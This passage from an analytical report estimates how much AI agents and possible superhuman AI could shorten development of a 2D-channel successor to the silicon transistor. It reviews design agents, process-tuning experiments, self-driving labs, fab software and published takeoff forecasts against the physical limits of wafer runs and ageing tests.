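Since 2024, much of the research has moved to agents based on large language models. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes a simple agent as a loop. A program prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step with a tool, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or the program reaches a set limit.

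*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of agents for digital chip design, covers systems that write circuit descriptions and others that check them for errors. Nvidia's VerilogCoder, for example, solved 94% of 156 short circuit-writing problems. But when Nvidia published a harder set of 783 problems in 2025, the best models at the time solved at most 34% of the code-writing tasks on the first attempt, and tasks that involved checking a design or reusing existing code were especially difficult. Newer models may well do better. *AutoSizer* (2026) describes agents that choose the dimensions of each transistor in an analog circuit.

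There are also a few examples from real products. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its agent AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had included the simplified version in a future AI chip. The improvement was small, though experts had already optimised the circuit, and Google didn't report how much design time AlphaEvolve saved.

Even a large gain in design speed would leave the transistor unchanged. A better layout can shorten the wires or remove a few thousand gates, but designers still work with the chipmaker's cell library, and the manufacturing process determines how well the transistors in it perform. Faster design would help a successor to the silicon transistor mainly once a working process and its design kit existed, when companies could bring out the first products sooner.

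### Engineers against algorithms

The best-known experiment on developing the manufacturing process itself comes from Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between engineers and algorithms. The task was to use plasma, a gas of charged particles, to etch a hole about 2,500 nm deep and 200 nm wide into silicon dioxide.

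For each recipe, players chose 11 settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. A simulator then returned six measurements and a picture of the resulting hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, based on Lam's real costs. The player who met all the targets for the least money won. Only about one random recipe in 33,000 would have succeeded.

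Three senior and three junior engineers took part. The best senior engineer finished at a cost of $105,000. The engineers made quick progress at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once, because fixing one often spoiled another.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the results depend on the settings, then picks the next recipe by balancing promising settings against ones with little data. Three versions made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 beat the best engineer. Lam let one unsuccessful attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

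The algorithms did badly because they had no built-in information about plasma. Each began with 32 random recipes, but testing every combination of a high and a low value for the 11 settings would take 2,048. The engineers already knew roughly what more pressure or less oxygen would do, so they wasted fewer tests. The algorithms also didn't use the pictures.

The pricing added to the algorithms' disadvantage. Engineers submitted about four recipes per batch, which works out to $1,250 per recipe. After its random start, each algorithm submitted recipes one at a time and paid $2,000 for each. If the 32 random recipes counted as one batch, an algorithm could afford only about 36 more before it had spent as much as the best engineer.

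Lam then had the best engineer do the early work and give an algorithm the data and a narrower range for each setting. When the engineer handed over too early, the algorithms had too little data and usually cost more than the engineer alone. Handing over too late wasted money on the engineer's slow final adjustments. At the best of the five handover points, the best algorithm brought the median cost down to $52,000, about half the engineer's cost.

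The result is careful but narrow. All the authors worked for Lam, the wafers were simulated, and etching this hole is one of hundreds of steps in making a chip. The researchers used simulation because real wafers would have cost too much and varied too much for a fair comparison. They picked the best handover point after seeing the results, and say engineers would need a way to recognise it in advance.

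The contest also measured cost rather than time. In the presentation *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (2024), Gottscho, a Lam executive who co-wrote the study, claims that the combination saves time as well. It may, but an algorithm that submits one recipe at a time must wait for each result, while an engineer can run four tests at once. According to Gottscho, taking electron microscope images of deep, narrow holes can take 12 to 120 hours, and processing them another 1 to 24. Choosing better recipes reduces the number of waits but not their length. Lam proposes measuring the hole in real time, which Gottscho says could make each cycle 100 times shorter.

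### What later work on process tuning found

*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain on a similar etching task. Their method found a good recipe in five iterations, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combination and 84 for a senior engineer. The group was mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, with one author from Lam.

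The comparison is less impressive than it looks. The other two figures came from Lam's paper rather than a new head-to-head test, and the experiment was again a simulation. The method also starts with a neural network trained on existing data about the machine, and the five iterations don't include collecting that data. Its equations also use the slope of each measurement with respect to each setting, which software can calculate but a real etching machine doesn't supply. Estimating the slopes by changing one setting at a time would take 11 extra runs per iteration, or about 60 runs in total for five iterations.

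Language models start with some engineering knowledge, so they may help with the problem that Lam's algorithms could not solve. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on optical proximity correction, a step between design and manufacture. Light blurs fine patterns, so engineers distort the mask to make the printed shapes come out right. The instructions for these distortions can run to thousands of lines, and fixing one bad spot can create another.

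Their agent reads process manuals, proposes a change, tests it with commercial lithography software and keeps notes on what it learned for the next attempt. After ten tests on each of 20 small layouts, it reduced the average worst error from 20.2 to 10.5 nm. Ordinary Bayesian optimization reached 19.8 nm, and the best of six other agents reached 17.1 nm. The notes helped. When the researchers stopped the agent from updating them, its error on one of the two layers rose from 5.4 to 8.1 nm.

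But no human engineers took part, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would outperform them or save them time. The layouts came from an academic 45-nm design kit, and an error of 10 nm would be far too large for a modern process. Li and colleagues are from ShanghaiTech University, the company ZeroShot and a Shanghai research centre.

Some AI agents now write recipes for real machines. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes one that controlled a sputtering system, which builds mirrors from alternating thin films. The researchers measured the mirrors with X-rays and compared them with a human's design, using a pass mark set beforehand. A person entered every measurement, so the agent couldn't alter its own score. The paper lists 16 ways the connection between the agent and the machine failed. This kind of test can show whether an agent writes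 usable recipes, but not whether it develops them faster than an engineer.

Learned models can also reduce the number of experiments. *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025) is about coating the inside of deep, narrow holes. In the simplest case, with one main reaction and one way for the reactive gas to be lost, pictures from two experiments were enough for a model to predict the required exposure time to within 5%.

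### Faster simulation

Lam's contest led to one of the clearest measurements of a speed-up. Gottscho gives these figures for testing one etching recipe:

| Method | Time per recipe | Cost per recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real machine | Half a day | $1,000 |
| Physics-based simulator | 8 minutes | $0.11 |
| Neural network trained on the simulator | 0.0013 seconds | $0.0000003 |

The network is about 370,000 times faster than the simulator, although training it took 240,533 simulations and about $30,000. It also copies the simulator's mistakes. Lam had adjusted the simulator until it showed the same general trends as real experiments. That makes it useful for comparing strategies, but it is not accurate enough to replace a test wafer.

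Similar methods speed up simulations of atoms. A standard quantum calculation takes roughly eight times as long when the number of atoms doubles. Researchers can instead train a model on many small quantum calculations and use it to predict the forces between atoms in a much larger system. The model's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. In 2020, a team from the United States and China used this approach to simulate more than 100 million atoms. Such models could help explain how 2D crystals grow or how metal damages them, but they become unreliable when atoms are arranged unlike those in the training examples.

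At the level of whole devices, the review *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* lists machine-learning models that can replace several kinds of simulation. One is a neural network that replaces a transistor's compact model and makes circuit simulations faster. This could help engineers prepare a design kit for a new transistor faster, once they have reliable measurements to train the network on.

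### Laboratories that run themselves

In an automated laboratory, an algorithm chooses experiments and robots or instruments carry them out. The 2026 survey *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* describes how a group at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot to search for a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction. The robot did 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with.

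The survey also covers CAMEO, a system closer to chipmaking. A team led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used it to search 177 compositions for a better material for phase-change memory, which stores data by switching between two arrangements of atoms. CAMEO found one in 10 hours, whereas the team estimated that measuring every composition would have taken 90 hours. The physical samples already existed, so CAMEO saved time only on measuring them.

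The most disputed claims come from A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and identify the products with X-rays. In 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, nearly all of them supposedly new. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

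A reanalysis of A-Lab's results found that the software had often misread the X-ray patterns. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metal atoms share the same positions at random. The predictions had treated those atoms as ordered, which made the compounds look new. The robots did work through recipes quickly, but the software's interpretation of the results was unreliable. A-Lab also makes powders, so we would learn little from even a flawless result about growing a perfect film on a wafer.

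The evidence that AI speeds up research is weaker for thin semiconductor films. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an automated search that adjusted temperature, power and two gas flows to make better gallium oxide films. A person then searched by hand, varying one setting at a time, and nearly matched the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. An algorithm should have a larger advantage when there are more settings and they affect one another.

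In 2020, a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore trained a model on about 300 past attempts to grow 2D crystals of MoS2. The model predicted well which recipes would work, but the group counted any crystal more than a micrometre across as a success, while a factory needs a film covering the whole wafer. Fudan's team also used machine learning to help tune the process for its MoS2 processor. Neither project shows how long the same work would have taken without machine learning.

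### AI in running fabs

Fabs have used statistical software for decades, and machine learning extends it. *Evolution of AI for Process Control* (Holt, 2025), a presentation by an executive of the software company PDF Solutions, describes how control software adjusts a machine's settings between wafers. The software uses measurements from the previous step to prepare for the next step, and measurements of the finished wafer to make corrections for later wafers.

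Measuring every wafer would slow the factory down. Virtual metrology avoids this by predicting the measurements from the machine's own sensor data, as *Development of Virtual Metrology Using Plasma Information Variables* explains, so engineers can measure only a sample of wafers. But a model trained on a stable silicon process would need new data for a new channel material, because the old relationships between sensor data and measurements might not hold.

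AI is also commonly used to inspect wafers. The pattern of failed chips on a wafer, such as a ring or a scratch, may indicate which machine caused the failures. A public collection called WM-811K contains maps of the failed chips on more than 800,000 real wafers, about 173,000 of them labelled by experts. Learned classifiers often name the pattern correctly more than 90% of the time, but a program that always answered "no pattern" would be right about 85% of the time, because that share of the labelled maps has no pattern.

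Software suppliers also offer more advanced tools. Siemens describes a system that predicts which parts of a design will cause manufacturing defects. It learns partly from failed chips that engineers have taken apart to find the cause. *SemiFA* (2026) presents a group of agents that write failure-analysis reports, and its developers believe the system is the first of its kind. Such tools could save engineers a lot of reading and writing. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they raise yield, because chipmakers rarely publish their yields, let alone comparisons with and without AI.

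### Could development fall to a third of today's time?

Chen (2026), a senior architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, reports in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that design problems that once took weeks or even three months to fix now often take days, and that test chips that took months are starting to take days. In one of the boldest forecasts, he finds it credible that development could shrink to a third of its current length, and he expects many advanced chips to take only six to nine months to develop.

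Chen works on such projects, so his account of faster design is useful evidence, but he gives no data. The claim about test chips is hard to reconcile with advanced manufacturing, where even a priority wafer run takes weeks. A turnaround of days may be possible with reprogrammable chips that imitate a new design, or with much simpler manufacturing processes.

Fab time also makes a threefold reduction difficult. Suppose a chip takes two years to develop, including two full wafer runs of three months each. Cutting the total to eight months would leave only two months for the work outside the fab, which now takes 18, so that work would have to go nine times faster. Chen himself expects manufacturing limits to become more noticeable as design speeds up.

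His forecast is about designing chips with an existing process. It shouldn't be applied to the 15 or more years the industry expects to need for a new channel material, because wafer runs and ageing tests make up much more of that work.

### Where the gains are

| Stage | Measured result | Tested on | Who measured it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block placement | Slower than ordinary software in public tests, better layouts in private ones | Chip designs | Academic critics; Google |
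| Writing circuits | 94% of short problems solved, far fewer hard ones in 2025 | Benchmarks | Nvidia |
| Lithography correction | Worst error roughly halved | Simulation | A university and a company |
| Tuning an etch | Cost halved | Simulation | Lam |
| Simulating an etch | About 370,000 times faster | Computer | Lam |
| Searching for materials | Nine times less measuring time | Real samples | The system's developers |
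| Growing 2D crystals | Good predictions of success, no measured time saving | Past experiments | A university |
| Running a fab | Good recognition of failure patterns, no measured gain in yield | Real wafer data | Academic groups |

The largest gains are in calculation. The ninefold saving in the materials search is the only gain measured on real samples. None of the studies measured progress on the slowest parts of a new transistor process, such as raising the yield of complete chips or proving that they last ten years.

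## Which parts of the work could superhuman AI speed up, and which not?

Superhuman AI could do all the thinking in transistor research, but it couldn't speed up wafer runs or machine deliveries much without money or robots. It could still shorten the project greatly if it needed far fewer wafer runs than human engineers do. Much of the disagreement about the speed-up is about how many runs an ideal researcher would still have to do one after another.

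### How much of the delay is thinking?

Engineers turning a laboratory device into a factory process spend a lot of time reading, discussing results and waiting for busy colleagues. Hiring more people helps only slowly. Tom Davidson, who studied the pace of AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that new recruits can take years to contribute to leading-edge hardware research. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles progress, because people duplicate each other's work and some tasks are hard to divide.

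AI would avoid most of the hiring problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a company could train one automated researcher and then copy it. But the AI would need to know what the engineers know. Forethought expects chip research to be harder to automate than software research, partly because experts pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship. Even superhuman AI would need a chipmaker's private records to learn what went wrong on past wafers and which machines tend to drift.

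Physical work limits the gain. As Aschenbrenner says of automation in general, if AI does 70% of a job, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. Suppose thinking takes a fraction f of a project's time and AI makes it s times faster, while the physical work takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If thinking takes 70% of a project's time and becomes instant, the project goes 3.3 times faster. The gain is much smaller for a full cycle of making wafers, measuring them and choosing the next change. If the wafers spend three months in the fab and engineers take another month to do the rest, instant decisions save at most a quarter of the time.

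Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives an extreme example of the same problem. In its model of the economy, unlimited thinking raises total output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stay the same. But research improves technology, so AI could eventually raise output by more than that.

The formula also treats the amount of physical work as fixed, although a good idea can make many experiments unnecessary. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with each task. He compares adding intelligence to hiring pilots, which does little for an air force that has run out of planes.

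Amodei thinks more intelligence would help biology a lot, because a few people make many of the big discoveries and could often have made them earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before they realised they could use it to edit genes.

A better researcher might have found some transistor advances sooner. Sun and colleagues' oxygen treatment and imec's contacts beneath the crystal both depended on changing the order of the fabrication steps, and neither idea seems to have depended on a new machine. To raise the yield of a factory process, however, engineers first have to make enough chips to see what goes wrong.

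### Could simulation replace test wafers?

If a simulator could predict the yield of a complete process, engineers could do most of their learning cycles on a computer. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could reuse existing data and replace some physical experiments with high-quality simulations in fields such as materials science. It also describes AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. By some measures, finding these structures experimentally would have taken millions of researcher-years.

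AlphaFold was trained on more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. No comparable factory data exist for 2D transistors, because no factory has made them in volume.

Simulation has also replaced many physical tests in aircraft design. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. But a ground test of the 787 exposed a weakness where the wings joined the body, and Boeing postponed the first flight to strengthen the joint. Flight testing then took more than a year and a half.

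Nuclear weapons research includes one case where simulation succeeded and one where it failed. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. It checks its weapons with simulations and smaller experiments, but it can also draw on data from over 1,000 earlier explosions, and most of the weapons are old designs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does some of this work, also used simulations to design fusion experiments at its National Ignition Facility. The laboratory hoped that by 2012 the fusion fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered. Its experiments fell far short, and it reached that goal only in December 2022.

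In these cases, simulation worked best when engineers had plenty of data on similar designs. A new silicon node is similar to the one before it, so simulation could probably replace many of its test runs. The first factory process for a 2D channel would be more like the fusion experiments.

An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States thinks that even a perfect analyst would need real wafers. The engineer points out that manufacturing steps interact, that some faults appear only in volume production, and that sensors may not record the signal that would explain a fault. Also, no one can simulate a kind of defect that they don't know exists.

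The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that the need for real-world experience limits how fast technology can advance. For example, developers of self-driving cars had to collect driving data gradually because mistakes could kill people. Engineers on a pilot line can take bigger risks, since a failed experiment usually ruins only some wafers. The safety part of the argument therefore applies less to transistor research, but engineers still have to learn from real production.

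A simulator could save time even if it can't predict the final yield. If half of all full runs fail for reasons a better simulator could predict, engineers could skip those runs and finish in about half the time. AI could also plan cheap experiments to improve the simulator. These experiments would probably work better for contacts, insulators and crystal growth than for rare defects, because a small sample is enough to measure a contact's resistance or an insulator's leakage.

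### How much can parallel experiments help?

Running experiments side by side can save a lot of time. Suppose engineers need to find the best of 1,000 values for one setting, and each wafer shows only whether its own value was too high or too low. If they test one wafer at a time and halve the range after each result, they need ten runs. If they test 25 wafers with different values in each run, they divide the range into 26 parts each time and need three runs. With 999 wafers, they need only one. At three months a run, testing 999 wafers at once reduces the wait from two and a half years to three months.

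Interactions between settings are harder to find, but careful planning helps with them too. Suppose only 20 of the 125,000 pairs of settings in a 500-step process matter. There are about 2²⁷⁸ ways to choose those 20 pairs, so if each wafer provided one reliable yes-or-no result, the search would take at least 278 wafers, or 12 batches. An experimenter could in principle get close to that minimum by changing many settings at once on every wafer. Random variation between wafers would increase the number of wafers needed, and more detailed measurements would reduce it.

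This calculation favours AI, because people find it very hard to plan and interpret hundreds of overlapping changes. Forethought goes further and argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choose and analyse them.

But engineers can't do every experiment at the same time, because one problem can hide another. For example, they can't measure how a transistor's current changes with age if its contacts don't conduct. If ten problems each hide the next, engineers need ten runs to find them all, however many wafers they put in each run. They can reduce that number with short runs and test structures that isolate one part of the transistor. Amodei makes the same point about science in general, and lists hardware and materials science among the fields limited by the speed of the physical world. He thinks a major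 project may take a minimum amount of time that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

Aschenbrenner gives the most detailed argument that AI would choose better experiments, but he is writing about AI research, where the experiments run on computers. He doesn't expect a million times more researchers to make progress a million times faster, because they would have to share the same computers, but he expects them to use those computers at least ten times more effectively. Colleagues at AI companies told him that most projects could save a factor of 3 to 10 by avoiding errors and running only the most informative experiments.

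Part of his argument applies to chips. AI could check every instruction before a wafer enters the fab, and it could learn to predict some results without testing. But AI researchers can try an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one, whereas a small sample of transistors won't reveal rare faults. A more efficient AI algorithm also lets researchers run more experiments on the same computers, but a better transistor doesn't make the next wafer finish sooner.

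Ageing tests benefit less from parallel work because parts that wear out tend to fail late and close together. Engineers commonly use the Weibull model for such failures. In this model, the expected time to the first failure among N parts is proportional to N^(−1/β), where β is larger when failures are more concentrated late in life. If β is 3, testing 1,000 times as many parts brings the first failure only ten times sooner, compared with 1,000 times sooner if parts failed at a constant rate.

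Such a test could show in 100 hours what would otherwise take 1,000. But the earliest failures may come from manufacturing flaws rather than the slow wear that matters after ten years. AI could propose a better model of the wear, but engineers would still need some long tests to check it for a new material.

### What could more money buy?

Queues cause some of the delay, and money can remove many of them. Giving development wafers priority might cut a full run from three months to six weeks. A fab line used only for development, with spare machines at every step, might be faster still. Forethought expects physical experiments to become more valuable when thinking is abundant, so companies would have strong reasons to buy more equipment and move people into laboratory work.

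Money also lets engineers try several approaches at once. If each version of a 2D process takes two years to test and has a 20% chance of working, testing them one after another would take ten years on average to find one that works. Five pilot lines running in parallel would have a 67% chance of at least one success within two years, and ten lines would have an 89% chance. This assumes that the versions fail independently. If they all depend on the same method of transferring crystals and that method doesn't work, every line will fail.

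Equipment is less of an obstacle for pilot lines than for mass production. Five lines with one EUV machine each would need only a small share of ASML's yearly output, and a company or government could pay to move up the queue. Moving a whole industry to new fabs is harder. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in AI computing adds about a year to the lead time.

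Companies would also need a reason to spend the money. On today's roadmaps, 2D channels come only after several more generations of silicon. Superhuman AI would also help engineers improve silicon, and they would learn faster on silicon because they have more data about it. Companies might then reach the end of silicon's roadmap and want a replacement sooner, or they might find new ways to keep using silicon.

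### What would robots add?

Capable robots could build fabs and both make and install the tools inside them. Forethought describes an economy in which robots mine materials, assemble more robots and build new factories with little human labour. It expects a gradual start because people would have to help build the first advanced robots. The main barriers are control and cost. Forethought wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, but improving fast. Aschenbrenner expects AI far smarter than humans to solve robotics soon, followed by rapid industrial growth.

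The Samsung engineer thinks robots would add little even if they were available now. Leading-edge fabs already move and process wafers automatically, using machines that are cleaner and more reliable than a humanoid robot would be. People mostly do maintenance and repairs, where fitting the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. The engineer also thinks training technicians is faster than building millions of robots. Entry-level courses take 8 to 10 weeks, and a full qualification about two years.

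This argument is good for running a fab but weaker for building one. Construction and toolmaking take a lot of human labour, and robots could do many of those jobs around the clock. They would also help in places where specialists are scarce, as TSMC found they were in Arizona.

Some waits don't depend on labour. Ordinary concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment may need weeks or months of test runs to reveal faults. Builders can sometimes avoid such waits, for example by using parts made elsewhere. Forethought argues that production could be much faster because fruit flies, whose brains compute, can double their numbers within days. But a fly's brain doesn't need billions of nearly identical transistors, and Forethought accepts that machines may not be able to make general-purpose chips that fast.

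### What the published estimates measure

Forethought describes three feedback loops in which better AI helps produce even better AI.

| Loop | What AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | All thinking in chip research and design | Months to integrate a change into fabs, then many months to make the chips | About 65% |
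| Chip production | All work in building and running fabs, including physical work | Years to build fabs | About 80% |

Progress accelerates in this sense if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. In the last loop, the same test applies to doubling the robots and factories. In the past, computing power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of total spending on hardware research. Forethought expects a smaller gain from thinking alone, especially as chips approach physical limits, but still probably more than one doubling. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90% with all three loops. These estimates don't account for regulation or conflict.

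They are also weak evidence about when silicon will be replaced. A chip can improve through better design, denser circuits or new memory without a new channel material. Forethought notes that basic materials science sometimes takes a very long time to affect chips, but it expects chip design and ASML's research to matter more and AI to shorten the long delays over time. Replacing the channel material depends on basic materials science, so a delay of months is too short for it.

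Davidson's model of AI progress includes a similar delay between the design of a chip and its commercial release. The standard value is one year, an average over improvements that need new fabs and those that don't. The cautious value is 2.5 years, roughly the time it takes to build a fab, and the most optimistic is zero, for designs that existing production lines can make immediately. After the delay, it takes months or years more to make enough of the new chips to matter. The delay begins when the chip design is finished, so it doesn't include the years spent developing a new transistor process. It would be longer if toolmakers had to build their own factories.

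The Samsung engineer forecasts that AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of total chip output from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1% over the next two to three years. Growth in advanced chip output would rise from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Both growth rates would be 20–30% higher, but after three years the world would be making only about 8–11% more advanced chips than it would have otherwise. The engineer is fairly confident about the bottlenecks but calls the growth figures a guess.

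That forecast is about making more of today's chips. It shouldn't be applied to research on a new transistor, where better ideas could save whole wafer runs. But the engineer's list of what would make a much larger speed-up plausible is also useful for judging how fast a new transistor could arrive:

- AI predicts the yield of a process accurately without running wafers.
- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
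- Builders get full-strength concrete in hours instead of weeks.
- Someone invents a way to print fine patterns that replaces EUV and is quick to manufacture.
- Other industries turn out to have eliminated repeated physical tests through automation.

ASML hopes to make about 110 machines in 2028, so 200 would be less than double its existing plan, though the engineer wants to see that many within two years. Aircraft and nuclear weapons partly meet the last condition, since simulation greatly reduced the number of tests but did not eliminate physical experiments.

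Forethought makes a much bolder forecast, that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In its simple model, this requires research effort to grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. Forethought raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and more thinking can't make up for delays that it doesn't shorten. Forethought also argues that progress as a whole doesn't have to wait for the slowest fields. The world could therefore see a century of progress in mathematics and software while chips still used silicon transistors.

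### How many runs in a row?

The minimum time to develop a process is roughly the number of full runs that must happen one after another, times the length of each run, plus the time for any ageing tests that can't overlap with them. Neither Amodei nor Forethought estimates the number of runs for chips. In the earlier illustration, where each full cycle halved the fault rate, it took 36 cycles to get from imec's 6% to one in a trillion. The table shows how much time AI would save if it needed fewer cycles.

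| Full cycles needed | Time at 3 months each | Time at 6 weeks each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 9 years | 4.5 years |
| 18 | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 12 | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 1 year | 6 months |

Halving the number of cycles to 18 would match the saving in Lam's etching contest, although Lam measured cost on a single simulated step. The rows with 12 and 4 cycles roughly match the 3- to 10-fold savings that Aschenbrenner's colleagues expect in AI research. Those savings are in computing, so they may not apply to wafer runs.

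Even a perfect researcher would presumably need a few full runs. The first would reveal faults that only complete chips show, the second would test the corrections, and the third would supply chips from the final process for ageing tests. Three six-week runs plus six weeks of testing would take about six months. A first attempt at a completely new factory process would probably take longer.

More intelligence might reduce the number of runs further. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter objects that Amodei imagines AI that works like the best human experts but up to 100 times faster, when it could become radically smarter than they are. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei responds to this kind of objection by saying that he expects AI to keep getting smarter, but that factors other than intelligence will limit what it can do. A radically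 smarter AI could learn more from each wafer, but it couldn't learn what the wafer doesn't show, such as the effect of dirt that builds up in a machine later.

Superhuman AI could plausibly cut the number of full runs by a factor of two to five, though the evidence is indirect because nobody has tried superhuman AI in a fab. A larger reduction is most likely in early research on contacts, insulators and crystal growth, where short experiments give clear answers. It is least likely in the last stages of raising yield, when the remaining faults are rare and have unfamiliar causes.

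### Three cases

Any forecast of how long it would take to replace the silicon transistor with AI's help has to specify which physical resources the AI can use. Three cases cover most of the disagreement.

| Case | Money and machines | Physical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking only | Today's budgets, pilot lines and queues | People and existing machines |
| Thinking and money | Several pilot lines at once, priority wafers, and tools ordered before the process is finished | People and existing machines |
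| Thinking, money and robots | The same, with robots helping to make more tools | Robots that can do skilled manual work, once there are enough of them |

In the thinking-only case, AI makes better decisions and needs fewer full runs, but each run takes about as long as it does now. Chipmakers order equipment and build fabs on their usual schedule.

With ample money, a full run takes about six weeks, and engineers test several versions of the process at the same time. Chipmakers also risk buying machines that may not suit the final process. ASML and other suppliers can expand only as fast as people can build and equip their factories.

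The robots in the last case take time to become available, because people and existing factories have to make the first ones and fabs have to test them before using them near expensive machines. Once there are enough of them, they can shorten construction, tool assembly and installation. The work still has to wait for films to grow, wafers to pass through hundreds of steps and chips to age in hot ovens.

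## What do the stages add up to?

The time to a first product depends mostly on how many rounds of test wafers must run in sequence, how long each round takes, and how early chipmakers order their equipment. With plausible but partly invented inputs, a 2D-channel transistor takes 11 to 25 years without AI acceleration. Superhuman AI shortens that to about 4 to 13 years if it only does the thinking, and to 2 to 5 years if chipmakers also spend freely. These totals illustrate how the stages combine and are not a forecast.

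### The formula and its ceiling

Each stage of the work takes

time = H/s + n × c + w

H is the time the project spends waiting for people to think, and s is how many times faster AI does that thinking. H excludes thinking that engineers do while wafers are in the fab, because it doesn't delay the project. The number of physical cycles that must happen one after another is n, and the length of each is c. The fixed waiting time, such as for deliveries and ageing tests, is w.

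If a programme takes 15 years and 60% of that is physical work, infinitely fast thinking would remove the other six years and leave nine. The programme would therefore run at most about 1.7 times as fast.

That ceiling assumes AI would run every experiment that people would have run. If the physical work includes 40 three-month cycles, they take 10 years. An AI that learned four times as much from each cycle would need only 10 cycles, or 2.5 years. In the formula, faster thinking lowers only the first term, while better thinking also lowers n, the number of cycles.

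### How long is a cycle?

Fabs usually take 1 to 1.5 days per patterned layer, and the best take 0.8, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. The article predates the use of EUV in production, but its figures still give a reasonable range. A full run of 80 to 100 layers takes two to five months.

Wafers spend much of that time in queues. In a steadily running fab, a batch's average time in the fab, in months, equals the number of batches there divided by the number started each month. With 12,000 batches in the fab and 4,000 starts a month, the average is three months. If the chipmaker bought enough spare machines to keep only 6,000 batches in the fab at the same starting rate, the average would fall to six weeks.

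Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips, is trying something similar. Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, reports that the company promises a cycle time of 50 days instead of the typical 120, and 15 days for urgent batches. It processes wafers one at a time at every step, so they don't wait for a batch to fill a machine. Slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus include a simulation, from a conference paper published in 2000, in which this approach and smaller batches cut cycle time by 60%. That is close to the 58% cut Rapidus promises, but the company has yet to show it in mass production.

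heise online's *1 Terawatt of AI chips* reports that Elon Musk expects a larger gain from his Terafab project, with chip development going about ten times faster when mask-making, chip production and testing are in one building. Eliminating the wait for masks wouldn't be enough to achieve that. Semiconductor Engineering puts the expected turnaround for a mask at the 10-nm and 7-nm nodes at about 9.5 days, only about a tenth of a 100-day loop.

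### The inputs for a 2D transistor

The count starts from the 2D transistors that imec, ASML and TSMC showed in June 2026. It assumes that chipmakers want the new channel as soon as it is ready, and that in the AI cases superhuman AI is available from the first day. "Sourced" inputs come from published figures, although choosing a range takes some judgement. The weakest input is the number of cycles a process needs, because nobody seems to publish it.

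| Input | Low | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device research: thinking | 1 year | 3 years | Assumed |
| Device research: short cycles of 1 month | 24 | 48 | Assumed |
| Integration on a pilot line: thinking | 1 year | 3 years | Assumed |
| Integration: full cycles | 15 | 40 | Assumed; 15 is about what fits into four years |
| Length of a full cycle | 3 months | 3 months | Sourced |
| Qualification: thinking | 3 months | 6 months | Assumed |
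| Qualification: rounds | 2 | 4 | Assumed |
| Length of a qualification round | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Sourced: one full run and a six-week ageing test |
| Equipping fabs | 3 years | 5 years | Sourced |
| Ramp to full output | 1 year | 2 years | Sourced |

These inputs give 12 to 24 months for qualification. When Intel was preparing its 45-nm process, eWeek reported that the company typically made its test chip about 18 months before full manufacturing, the middle of that range.

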